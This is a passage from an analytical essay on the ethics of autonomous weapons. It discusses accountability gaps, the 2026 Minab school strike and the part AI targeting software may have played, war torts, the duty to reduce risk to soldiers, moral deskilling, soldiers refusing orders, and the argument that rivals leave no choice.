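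Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare the problem with engineering, where regulators decide how much risk of failure is tolerable. If a product stays within a fair limit, an accident may be nobody's fault, and the product may still be acceptable to use. The comparison fits war less well, because the people at risk from a bridge are usually those who benefit from using it, which isn't true of a nurse killed when a drone hits an ambulance.

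The fourth premise is true of current machines. An army can delete the drone's software, and should, but the software won't mind.

### Whom people blame

*AI in the Sky* (Bertram Malle and colleagues, 2019) reports three surveys of how people assign blame for deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound when the strike might kill a child. Some participants read that a human drone pilot made the decision, and others that an AI or an autonomous drone did. Of those who read about the AI, 72 percent were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51 percent of those who read about the autonomous drone. Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the human pilot, and more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead.

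However, people tended to excuse a human pilot for launching a strike because his superiors had approved it, and were less willing to excuse a machine for the same reason. Malle and colleagues think this is because people don't see a machine as part of a chain of command. In two earlier online experiments with 316 participants, Malle and other researchers found that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

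In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Walsh studied whom people blame when an autonomous weapon causes harm. His participants still blamed political and military leaders, but they also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers. This counts against the fear that the public will blame the weapon and hold no person responsible.

Supervised weapons may produce a different kind of unfairness, in which the human supervisor takes too much of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the person more. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. A drone operator with two seconds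 to override a bad decision might well be blamed in the same way.

These experiments cannot establish who deserves blame, and their participants were reading a short story online and had not lost relatives to such a killing. The results do suggest that people would find a responsibility gap hard to accept, because they keep looking for someone to blame.

### Intent and recklessness

Criminal guilt depends on what a particular person had in mind. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, makes it a war crime to attack medical vehicles intentionally. An operator who launched a drone knowing that the only vehicle on the road was an ambulance would be guilty. The operator in our case thought he was sending the drone after trucks, so he would not be.

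The harder cases involve recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. (Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which had already called for a war crimes investigation of the attack.) The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in its 2003 Galić judgment that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, which is enough for a war crime. The American military, however, usually takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The US military code also contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge ordinary offences such as murder, which fit mistaken targeting badly.

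If the commander had read the appendix and still sent the drone down the road to a field hospital, she would have knowingly taken a one in ten chance with each ambulance it met. The Yugoslav tribunal might well have convicted her, but an American court-martial might not. If nobody had shown her the appendix, she was not reckless about ambulances, though she may have been too trusting. The official who read the summary was careless, but carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime. A developer who hid the test results could face fraud charges at home, but those would punish the lie to a customer, not the deaths of three people.

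### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if her subordinates commit war crimes that she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is a lower standard than recklessness, which can make it easier to hold senior people responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine doesn't cover killings by a drone, because a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A general who ignores reports about a cruel lieutenant may therefore be guilty under this doctrine, but one who ignores reports about a faulty drone is guilty only if his own conduct amounts to a crime.

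States are easier to hold accountable, because a state is responsible for what its forces do and nobody has to prove what any one person intended. Kumar writes that a state that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The state in our example had the test results and bought a drone that nobody could call off, so it would have a hard time arguing that it did everything feasible.

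A state is responsible only if it committed a breach. If the tests had been thorough and had found no problem with ambulances, the attack might count as an honest mistake, and the families would have no right to anything. Even when there was a breach, families usually can't take a foreign government to court. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the United States and the makers of the Aegis system, but an American appeals court rejected the case in 1992.

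### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. American officers had produced the target coordinates, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The case is a useful test because people were formally in charge at every stage, and if accountability depends on that, it should have worked here.

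The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so most of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials. They told the Los Angeles Times that the site was on record as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been. By about 2016, Iran had walled the school off from the rest of the base. Satellite pictures from 2018 show painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. One American analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

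Several later checks could have caught the error. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, explains that each entry in the database has a particular agency that must keep it up to date. In this case it was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the attack. Lawyers then review a target, and a three-star commander normally approves it. But the planners were in a hurry because American and Israeli forces planned to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the school, although officials said it was unclear whether a review would have saved it.

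Accounts differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a September Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that United Nations investigators found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. That intelligence would have been recent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone simply failed to check an old entry. Both may be true, but only the unpublished report could settle the question.

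### Did AI play a part?

Many people blamed AI within days. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting software, whose American version ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for missing the changes in the pictures or failing to update the database. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, thought Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause, based on reporting by the New York Times.

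The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September described a larger role for AI. They said Maven had cut the time for preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff relied on it too much because they expected it to flag outdated information. Nobody seems to know why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

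These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The false entry was a years-old human error, and there is no good evidence that AI mistook the school for a base. Software probably helped move the error quickly through a process in which a person might once have stopped to look, and automation bias may have made people less likely to question it. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake, and he may be right, but nobody had set up the software to check for schools. Palantir has since added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind each target, which an unnamed source says has already found some anomalies.

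### Who has answered for Minab

The United Nations investigators concluded that the strike was a war crime. In their view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. This is a serious finding about a country, but to convict anyone, a court would have to find a person who knew of that risk. The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed, but there is no sign that he or she was involved in the strike. Whoever approved it may have seen only an entry marked as a Guard facility. As with the ambulance, all the knowledge existed within the state, but perhaps no single person had all of it.

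Bo goes further than the evidence allows. She argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that it is hard to deny the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk. Gross carelessness can be evidence of recklessness. But a person who wrongly trusts a database isn't consciously accepting a risk unless he knows that its entries become outdated and that nobody has checked the entry he is relying on. Some of the staff surely knew that entries become outdated, but an investigation should find out whether anyone knew that this one hadn't been checked.

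More senior people might bear command responsibility if a subordinate was criminally reckless. Kumar thinks investigators should also ask whether Hegseth's cuts helped cause the attack, though she calls his own role an open question. He made those cuts long before anyone chose the first day's targets, so he resembles the official who approves the drone more than the commander who launches it.

Nobody has yet publicly answered for the strike on the school. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. In July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff had known within hours. The full investigation had been nearly complete for months when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted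 to hold it back until after the elections. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. The elections have passed, and the report does not appear to have come out. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can use Minab to argue that accountability is already so poor that machines could hardly make it worse. Kunduz, Afghanistan, is one of many other examples. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital there and killed 42 people. The military accepted that some of its personnel had broken the rules and disciplined them, but it did not call the attack a war crime, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

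This reply confuses people who go unpunished with people nobody could fairly punish. At Minab there are real candidates for blame, and a willing government could name them, whereas in Sparrow's gap there would be no one to name. A legal system that lets guilty people off needs better enforcement, and its failures are a strange reason to adopt weapons that might leave no one guilty. Minab does count against the claim that keeping a human in the loop guarantees that somebody answers. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and somebody presumably made that decision at Minab.

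### Signatures and records

An army could close much of the gap by deciding in advance who answers for what. In the ambulance case, it could require the developer to report error rates for each type of vehicle, and the official to sign for the error rate he accepts and any limits on use, such as a ban within ten kilometres of a hospital. The commander would sign that she had read the limits. If she then sent the drone down the hospital road, a prosecutor could prove she knew the limits. If she kept to the limits and the drone still destroyed an ambulance, the official would have to explain why he accepted that error rate.

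According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 makes commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever automated tool they use. The guidance warns against relying too heavily on AI, but also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Declaring a commander responsible doesn't make it fair to blame her unless she also had the drone's test results and was free not to use it.

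Records matter as much as signatures. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants the inquiry into the attack to examine all available information, including mission records and any video, however secret. Bo recommends systems that log each decision in a record that nobody can alter undetected. An autonomous drone could in some ways be easier to investigate than a frightened soldier, because it can store the image its camera captured and the label its software assigned. But a one-way drone destroys its memory when it explodes, and without a radio link it can't send the image back first. The log may also show that the software labelled the ambulance a truck but not why.

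These records would all belong to the state that carried out the attack. The Minab attack also produced records, and the families haven't seen them. Rules on testing and approval can make it possible to identify the person responsible, but someone outside the chain of command has to be able to read the records.

### War torts and the price of a death

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that states should pay compensation when these weapons cause serious violations of the laws of war, even if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation without anyone going to prison. Courts developed tort law partly because criminal law dealt badly with injuries caused by factories in the 19th century. In a later article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from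 any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

War torts would help the families of the people in the ambulance a great deal, because they would only have to establish that the army's drone had destroyed it, not who had read the appendix. The state would also have a reason to fix the software. The main practical weakness is that states would have to agree to accept this liability, and those that expect to use the most drones have the least reason to agree. Crootof intends war torts to supplement criminal law, not replace it.

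How well the incentive works depends on the size of the payment. Suppose the state must pay $100,000 for each death. If its drones mistakenly hit ten ambulances in 10,000 flights and killed three people in each, it would owe $3 million, or $300 a flight. Paying an American operator to launch and watch each drone costs about $159 a flight, so keeping the operator is cheaper if the operator would catch nearly all the mistakes. At $50,000 a death, the state would owe only $150 a flight, and an army that considered only money would remove the operator and accept the deaths.

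Charging an army for wrongful killings repeats the argument from cost, because it counts the deaths as an expense. A very high price would make the army behave better, but the army would still be treating a wrongful killing as something it may do as long as it pays. Parking fees work this way, whereas a fine is supposed to mean that the driver did something he wasn't allowed to do, even if he pays it.

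To answer for a wrong, a state has to tell the victims what happened, admit that it was wrong, let investigators follow the evidence to particular people, and punish those people if they deserve it. It should also pay compensation, which a family that has lost its only earner may need more urgently than an apology, but money doesn't replace the other steps. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. It didn't admit legal liability, and the Navy had already given the ship's captain a medal for his time in command.

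The families in Minab have had neither. Jeremy Scahill, a journalist who had spoken to witnesses of the attack, said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (October 2026) that Washington had not announced compensation or anything else. If it does pay, it will still owe the parents the name of whoever approved the target and an explanation of why nobody looked at a recent photograph first.

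## What becomes of the soldier

Keeping people close to an attack makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible for it, but it also risks their lives. The best moral case for replacing soldiers starts from this danger and does not depend on what a soldier costs. In his 2010 article *Moral Predators*, the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that a state must not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. He concluded that it has a duty to use remotely piloted drones wherever they can do the work of crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability.

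### The principle of unnecessary risk

Ryan Jenkins, who later wrote with Strawser, sets out the argument in a 2014 essay for the website 1000-Word Philosophy:

1. An army with a morally justified goal must keep the risk to its soldiers as low as it can without giving up something more important.
2. Using a drone instead of conventional forces usually lowers that risk.
3. Using a drone usually gives up nothing more important.
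4. So an army sometimes has a duty to use drones.

Few people would reject the first premise. A police chief who has a bomb-disposal robot, for example, shouldn't send an officer to do the job by hand.

Strawser attached several conditions to the principle, which *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes in full. The goal must be good, so an invader can't appeal to the principle. The safer method must not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. An officer may also send soldiers into danger if that achieves something no safer method can. For example, she may send a patrol on foot to ask villagers where the mines are, which a drone can't do.

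Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the duty to protect soldiers. According to a blog post, *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), he recommended that Western nations ban the development of these weapons while continuing to use remotely piloted drones. He later co-wrote *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which defends two objections to autonomous weapons.

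Even if those objections fail, the principle supports full autonomy less than it seems to. Replacing a Reaper pilot in Nevada saves nobody's life, and an army can often protect an operator near the front by moving her away. Suppose a brigade loses 30 of its 100 drone operators a year near the front, and would lose one if they all worked from a city in the rear. Moving them would save 29 operators a year, and full autonomy would save one more. Under the principle, the army should save that last operator too, but only if replacing her gives up nothing more important, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

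### Ukraine's missing soldiers

Ukraine has too few people to fight its invader. The Cipher Brief reports that some frontline units have as little as 30 percent of their authorised strength, compared with the usual 50 to 60 percent. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. Wounded soldiers wait between 24 and 72 hours for evacuation. An American veteran fighting in Ukraine said a friend had lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat.

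Fedorov's figures are more credible than most wartime numbers, because a minister has little reason to exaggerate desertion from his own army. The unit strengths come from an opinion article that doesn't explain who counted, though the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* also describes the shortage of personnel as chronic. The brigade that lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week is surely an extreme case. Its losses show that Russian units hunt operators, but that rate can't be applied to other brigades.

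The ground robots that held frontline positions for 45 days are the best evidence that machines can stand in for infantry. They needed reloading every 48 hours, so something or someone had to bring them ammunition about 22 times. Ukrainian officials called the episode a first in modern warfare, but The Cipher Brief gives neither the number of robots nor how often Russian troops attacked them, and a position is much easier to hold when it is rarely attacked. The Washington Examiner's *Man against machine*, a report from the Donbas front, argues that only soldiers can take, hold and defend territory. The robots are at most a partial counterexample, because soldiers were steering them.

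Fedorov may well want drones that choose their own targets, but his quoted words don't prove it. The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as his ultimate objective, but it quotes him as saying only that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", which better radio links could achieve. CSIS also found that Ukraine has no official definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

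GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but witnesses concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine. Strawser's principle supports their conclusion, because a drone that may attack its own side exposes soldiers to a lethal risk that a person checking the target could have prevented. An army that uses fully autonomous drones to protect its operators therefore has to consider the risk that those drones might kill its infantry.

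### Guilt as a risk

A soldier who comes home physically unhurt may still have been harmed by what he did. Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Erich Riesen thinks Strawser considered too few kinds of harm. He extends the principle so that a state must also avoid exposing its soldiers to unnecessary psychological and moral risk. By moral risk he means the risk of becoming guilty of a wrong.

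This extension gives the state a reason to replace even the drone pilot in Nevada. Riesen requires only that the machine obey the laws of war as well as remotely piloted systems do on average. If it does, he argues, the state has strong moral reasons to use it, because fewer people then have to make decisions about killing.

How much distress this would prevent depends on how drone crews experience their work. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, thought distance numbed people, so those who bombed from far away escaped the inner conflicts of the ground troops. One drone pilot in Qatar told the political scientist Peter W. Singer that his job was "like a video game". But Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper teams, found that physical distance doesn't automatically bring emotional distance. The crew of a low-flying Tornado jet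 may feel more detached from the people below than a Reaper crew does. Olsthoorn, who discusses all three, accepts that drone crews can suffer moral injury and post-traumatic stress like other soldiers.

Lee's research is better evidence than one pilot's boast, but it doesn't show how many crews suffer or how badly. Jenkins thinks drone pilots surely go through less than soldiers on crewed missions would. If so, remote control already prevents most of the psychological harm as well as most of the deaths. Strawser suggested moving pilots closer to the war so they wouldn't kill people at work and then drive to a child's football match. Given what has happened to operators in Ukraine, that looks like a bad trade.

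Autonomy would also leave some people exposed to moral injury. A supervisor who had two seconds to stop a drone from hitting a bus, and didn't, may blame herself for years, even if nobody else does. *Conscientious Centaurs* discusses moral injury in teams of people and machines, where such cases will arise. *A Taste of Armageddon* asks whether preventing moral injury obliges armies to replace soldiers, and treats the injury as a deterioration of character. On that view, an officer who sends out machines every night and has stopped caring whom they kill may have become a worse person without feeling any distress.

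Riesen's most original claim is that guilt is less bad when more people share it. He imagines that either one commander or a panel of 11 people, voting in secret, must decide whether to strike a house that holds three terrorists and three civilians. Even if both are equally likely to decide correctly, he prefers the panel, because he thinks the badness of guilt, like that of pain, rises faster than its amount. If it rises with the square of the amount, one commander with 11 units of guilt suffers 11² = 121 units of badness, while 11 people with one unit each suffer 11 in total. Autonomous weapons would spread guilt in the same way, from young soldiers to designers, testers, generals and regulators.

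Guilt probably doesn't divide like this. If 11 people push a man off a bridge together, each is fully guilty of killing him. Each may feel less guilty, but that's a poor reason to have people kill in groups. Riesen admits that a pilot with less responsibility might take less care, but answers that a machine's behaviour won't change. The people who build and approve the machine may well take less care, though. In the ambulance case from the discussion of accountability, the developer, the official and the commander shared the responsibility, and nobody read the appendix.

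Riesen is right that older and more powerful people should carry more of the blame than they do now. An army could start by blaming them for the attacks its soldiers already carry out.

### If only one side can die

In war, soldiers may do what would be murder for anyone else. The American legal scholar Paul Kahn, in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), linked this permission to the danger that soldiers on both sides share. His argument runs roughly as follows:

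1. Ordinary soldiers on both sides are morally innocent, because they didn't choose the war.
2. One innocent person may kill another only in self-defence.
3. A soldier acts in self-defence only if the enemy threatens him.
4. So an army that faces no risk may not kill enemy soldiers merely because they are soldiers.

Without mutual risk, he concluded, warfare "must become policing", with different rules and institutions. Police officers may generally shoot someone who is about to kill, but they must try to arrest a suspect who is asleep. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) similarly argues that the licence to kill comes from the willingness to die.

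The argument fits scruples that some soldiers have long had. The poet Robert Graves, serving in the First World War, decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing and unaware of him. Michael Walzer, the American philosopher of just war, sympathised with soldiers like Graves, though the laws of war let them shoot. Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College thinks these reluctant soldiers misunderstand war, which isn't meant to give both sides an equal chance. If sparing such men makes the war longer, more people may die overall.

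Kahn's third premise is the weak one, because it depends on whom the enemy must threaten. A Russian soldier may pose no danger to an operator steering a robot from Kyiv, but he threatens the Ukrainian infantry in the next trench and the people of the town behind it. If a threat to them is enough, the operator may attack him. Strawser would also reject the first premise, because he doesn't treat soldiers on both sides as moral equals. In his view, soldiers with a just cause have no duty to share the danger with those whose cause is unjust.

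The argument is much stronger when one side's entire population is safe, as when the United States attacks suspected militants in Yemen from bases on the other side of the world. But the United States was already doing this with remotely piloted aircraft, so autonomy doesn't create the problem, but it might make Kahn's remedy harder to carry out. Policing requires someone to decide what a particular person has done or is about to do, which is much harder for software to determine than whether an object is a tank.

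People who live under drones may also regard the attackers as cowards. Olsthoorn cites a Pakistani Taliban commander who said that every strike gave him three or four volunteers for suicide attacks, mostly relatives of the dead. He had reason to exaggerate, but if one-sided killing produces even a fraction of that number, it moves danger from soldiers to civilians. Strawser's reply to the charge of cowardice was "So be it", but he conceded that an army shouldn't use drones if studies showed that it was losing the support of the local population because of them.

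Walzer has a different reason for wanting soldiers to accept some risk, which is to protect civilians from the army attacking near them. He argues that merely not intending to kill civilians is too easy, and that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths even at some risk to themselves. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the aircraft would have bombed more precisely if they had flown lower, but they would have been in more danger.

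A drone can fly low without risking a pilot, so an army no longer always has to choose between protecting its soldiers and protecting the civilians below. Olsthoorn points out that rejecting drones because they put no pilot at risk might mean exposing both soldiers and villagers to more danger just to prove one's courage. He thinks restraint in using violence defines a soldier more than willingness to take risks does. That seems right, and it means the question about risk becomes how well each weapon spares civilians.

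Simpson and Müller apply a similar test to autonomous weapons, asking whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they hold that some would pass. Suppose that clearing a village with infantry would kill ten soldiers and five civilians, while sending machines would kill no soldiers and twelve civilians. The machines save three lives overall, but seven more civilians die so that ten soldiers can live. The machines are the better choice if only the number of deaths matters, but anyone concerned with fairness will ask why more villagers should die to keep the soldiers safe, particularly if the war isn't the villagers' own.

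### Judgment that nobody practises

People learn to judge when to use force by making that judgment themselves and having someone more experienced correct them. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that autonomous weapons would take away this practice and cause what she calls moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through disuse. The idea of deskilling comes from industry, where machinists lost their craft when factories bought automatic tools. Vallor follows Aristotle, who thought that people become brave or honest by repeatedly acting that way, until they can see for themselves what a new situation requires.

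She doesn't think a human supervisor solves the problem. People can competently overrule a decision only if they have made many like it themselves, and in an army where machines make all such decisions, nobody will have. Watching also teaches less than deciding. Suppose the software picks a wrong target 6 times in 1,000 and an officer supervises 200 attacks a year. The officer will see a wrong choice about once a year, and may not recognise it. As the software improves, the officer will have fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

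Vallor considers whether the engineers who program the machines could take over the moral work, but she sees no way for them to get the practice either, because books on the laws of war don't teach anyone to act well under pressure. She also doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight. A simulator can at least show officers a hundred wrong targets in a week, so it may teach them to recognize such targets, even if it can't teach them what being responsible for a death is like.

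She argues that the loss would matter even if the machines made better decisions than soldiers. She compares moral skill to craftsmanship, which people value even when a factory makes an equally good chair. But nobody dies because a chair is handmade. If the machines really did kill fewer bystanders, more bystanders would die if armies kept using soldiers to preserve their skills, and it would be hard to justify those deaths to the victims' families.

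Her practical argument is much better. Someone has to set the limits on an autonomous weapon, notice when those limits no longer suit the war, and take over when the enemy learns to fool the software. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision, even though an experienced surgeon might do slightly better, because future patients will need surgeons too. An army has the same reason to leave some decisions to people.

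Vallor says that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question, and nobody has shown that autonomous weapons do. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls the threat tangible and predicts a slackening in the ranks and, over a longer period, the loss of military ethics. But many soldiers have never had much practice at deciding whom to kill. A gunner who fires shells at a grid reference doesn't make that decision, and many others never fire at anyone. Some of an army's moral judgment also lies in its institutions, such as the lawyer who reviews the target list and the rule that a captain must call a colonel. A machine that skips those steps may damage that judgment more than one that replaces a rifleman.

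Technology can also improve people's judgment. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Vallor argues that new information technology may either weaken or strengthen moral skills. In her 2013 article, she suggests using AI to show soldiers morally important features of the battlefield, or to give them feedback on their own habits. She would restrict automated weapons to situations where human judgment regularly fails badly. That restriction would probably allow them to shoot down a missile in the last eight seconds before impact, but not to decide what to do about men digging beside a road at night.

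### Orders that people refuse

A government that wants to shoot its own citizens needs soldiers who are willing to do it. In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, tried to crush a mutiny at two camps in Manila while huge crowds protected the mutineers. Helicopter crews ordered to attack one of the camps landed inside it and changed sides, and Marcos fled the next day. Autonomous drones with the same orders would presumably have attacked.

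But soldiers often obey. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing against demonstrators, but even a general's refusal did not stop his troops. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers took his place, and in June the troops helped kill civilians in the streets. Refusal isn't always admirable either, since soldiers can also disobey an elected president and overthrow him.

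Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons leaves far fewer people who could refuse an order, although the weapons' defenders can point out that someone still has to load them, maintain them and tell them what to attack. Suppose each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. An operation that requires 1,000 soldiers would have about 50 refusals, while one that requires five technicians would have a 77 percent chance of having none (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A dictator can also choose five people for their loyalty far more easily than a thousand.

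If 50 of 1,000 soldiers refuse an order, the other 950 may still carry it out. The effect of the refusals depends on whether others join them, and soldiers do watch each other. If a crowd blocks a column of tanks and the first driver stops, the second has to decide whether to drive around him. Soldiers don't always face that choice, and it doesn't always end well, but autonomous machines will stop only if somebody has programmed them to, and the government that gives the order also controls the program.

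Remote control falls between soldiers on the battlefield and full autonomy. Each weapon still has a human operator who might refuse an order, but he sits in a room with only his superior behind him, where no demonstrator can talk to him.

The 200,000 Ukrainians who are absent without leave make this harder to judge, because they are also refusing to fight, most of them probably from exhaustion or fear rather than objection to the war. A state that depends on soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to fight, which is hard for a democracy under attack as well as for a dictator. Autonomous weapons would free both from that dependence. Ukraine would gain a great deal from this now, but Ukrainians would have to trust every later government with the same weapons.

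### Replaced or given other work

These losses would occur only if soldiers left the fight. On the substitution view, machines will do soldiers' work and armies will need fewer soldiers. On the augmentation view, machines change the work, so that people spend less time shooting and more on supervision, repair and judgment.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay gave the best-known defence of augmentation in their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*. They describe today's AI as a cheap way to make predictions, by which they mean filling in missing information from data. It may estimate an 80 percent chance that a lorry carries ammunition. Someone still has to judge whether 80 percent is enough, whether the ammunition matters today, and how bad it would be to destroy the lorry if it carried flour instead. When prediction becomes cheaper, armies use more of it, and good data and good judgment become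 more valuable because the predictions are useless without them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, and their enemies to attack the data and the judgment.

The battle of Pokrovsk partly supports that last prediction. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukraine had long used its superiority in drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and that Russia identified and attacked that superiority, which helped its troops advance faster. Replacing soldiers with drones had made the remaining operators, and the roads that supplied them, more valuable targets. The 45-day robots also fit the augmentation view, since soldiers largely moved from that position to a control room and a supply route.

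But some military jobs have disappeared. Maven let 20 people match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In a plan for 2009 to 2047, which Vallor quotes, the US Air Force expected that "relatively few mission directors will be needed" and that much of the skill would move to technology development offices. Civilians at software companies may now do some of those 2,000 jobs, and they have probably never seen a battlefield.

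Goldfarb and Lindsay may therefore be right that human judgment becomes more important, even as armies employ fewer people to exercise it. An officer who writes the targeting rules for 10,000 drones makes a decision that matters more than any a rifleman makes. She can make it once, in an office, months before the war, leaving 10,000 operators with nothing to judge. To make it well, she first needs years of experience with smaller decisions, in the jobs that autonomous weapons would remove.

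## The argument that rivals leave no choice, and the rules on offer

A government might accept that fully autonomous weapons weaken human control, blur responsibility and leave its officers out of practice, and still decide to use them because its enemies will. This argument from necessity doesn't depend on price. It runs:

1. Rival states will let machines choose and attack targets without human intervention.
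2. Machines decide faster than people and keep working when jamming cuts their radio links.
3. So an army that keeps a person in the loop will lose to one that doesn't.
4. A state may use whatever weapons it needs to avoid losing.
5. So a state should use fully autonomous weapons.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British defence official who told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop." In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Donald Trump similarly wrote that America's competitors were already using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

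### What rivals are doing

Some evidence supports the first premise. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently chose its exact target itself and had no antenna for a pilot to control it through. But an army that uses a few such drones may still have people choose the targets for the rest, and most drone attacks in Ukraine still seem to work that way. Trump gave no examples in his memorandum, and the British official was only predicting what adversaries would care about.

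The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 cites adversaries' advances in AI as one reason American forces may need completely autonomous systems. A Russian planner who reads that has as good a reason to delegate as an American planner who reads about Zaporizhzhia. Russia may well go ahead whatever the United States does, but each government should remember that its rivals treat its announcements as evidence.

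### When seconds matter

The second premise is most convincing in defence against missiles. If an anti-ship missile flying at 800 metres a second appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a warship, the crew has about 31 seconds before it hits. If they need ten seconds to identify the missile and ten more to approve a shot, the interceptor has 11 seconds left to reach it. If four missiles arrive together, the crew will probably run out of time, so a navy that insisted on human approval for every shot could lose the ship.

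This is a good reason to let the ship's defences fire by themselves under supervision, which some naval weapons have been able to do for decades, but a poor reason to let a drone hunt people in a town.

An army can also speed up its defences by approving weapons faster, without changing who decides to fire. Getting interceptors to a base three months earlier helps it far more than saving its operators three seconds. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on 28 September Pete Hegseth told officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. He also told the services to reuse each other's safety tests and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The department said the memo didn't change the rules for using these weapons in operations.

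In attacks on ground targets, the human decision is often a small part of the delay. If a drone needs 20 minutes to reach a truck and a reviewer then needs one minute to check the target, removing the reviewer shortens the attack by about 5 percent. If the reviewer checks the target while the drone is in the air, removing her saves no time.

Speed matters more when a target appears only briefly, such as a rocket launcher that fires and then drives into a barn. An army that requires approval will miss some of these launchers, and some of them will fire again and kill people. That is a serious harm, but it is far less than losing the war.

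### When jamming cuts the link

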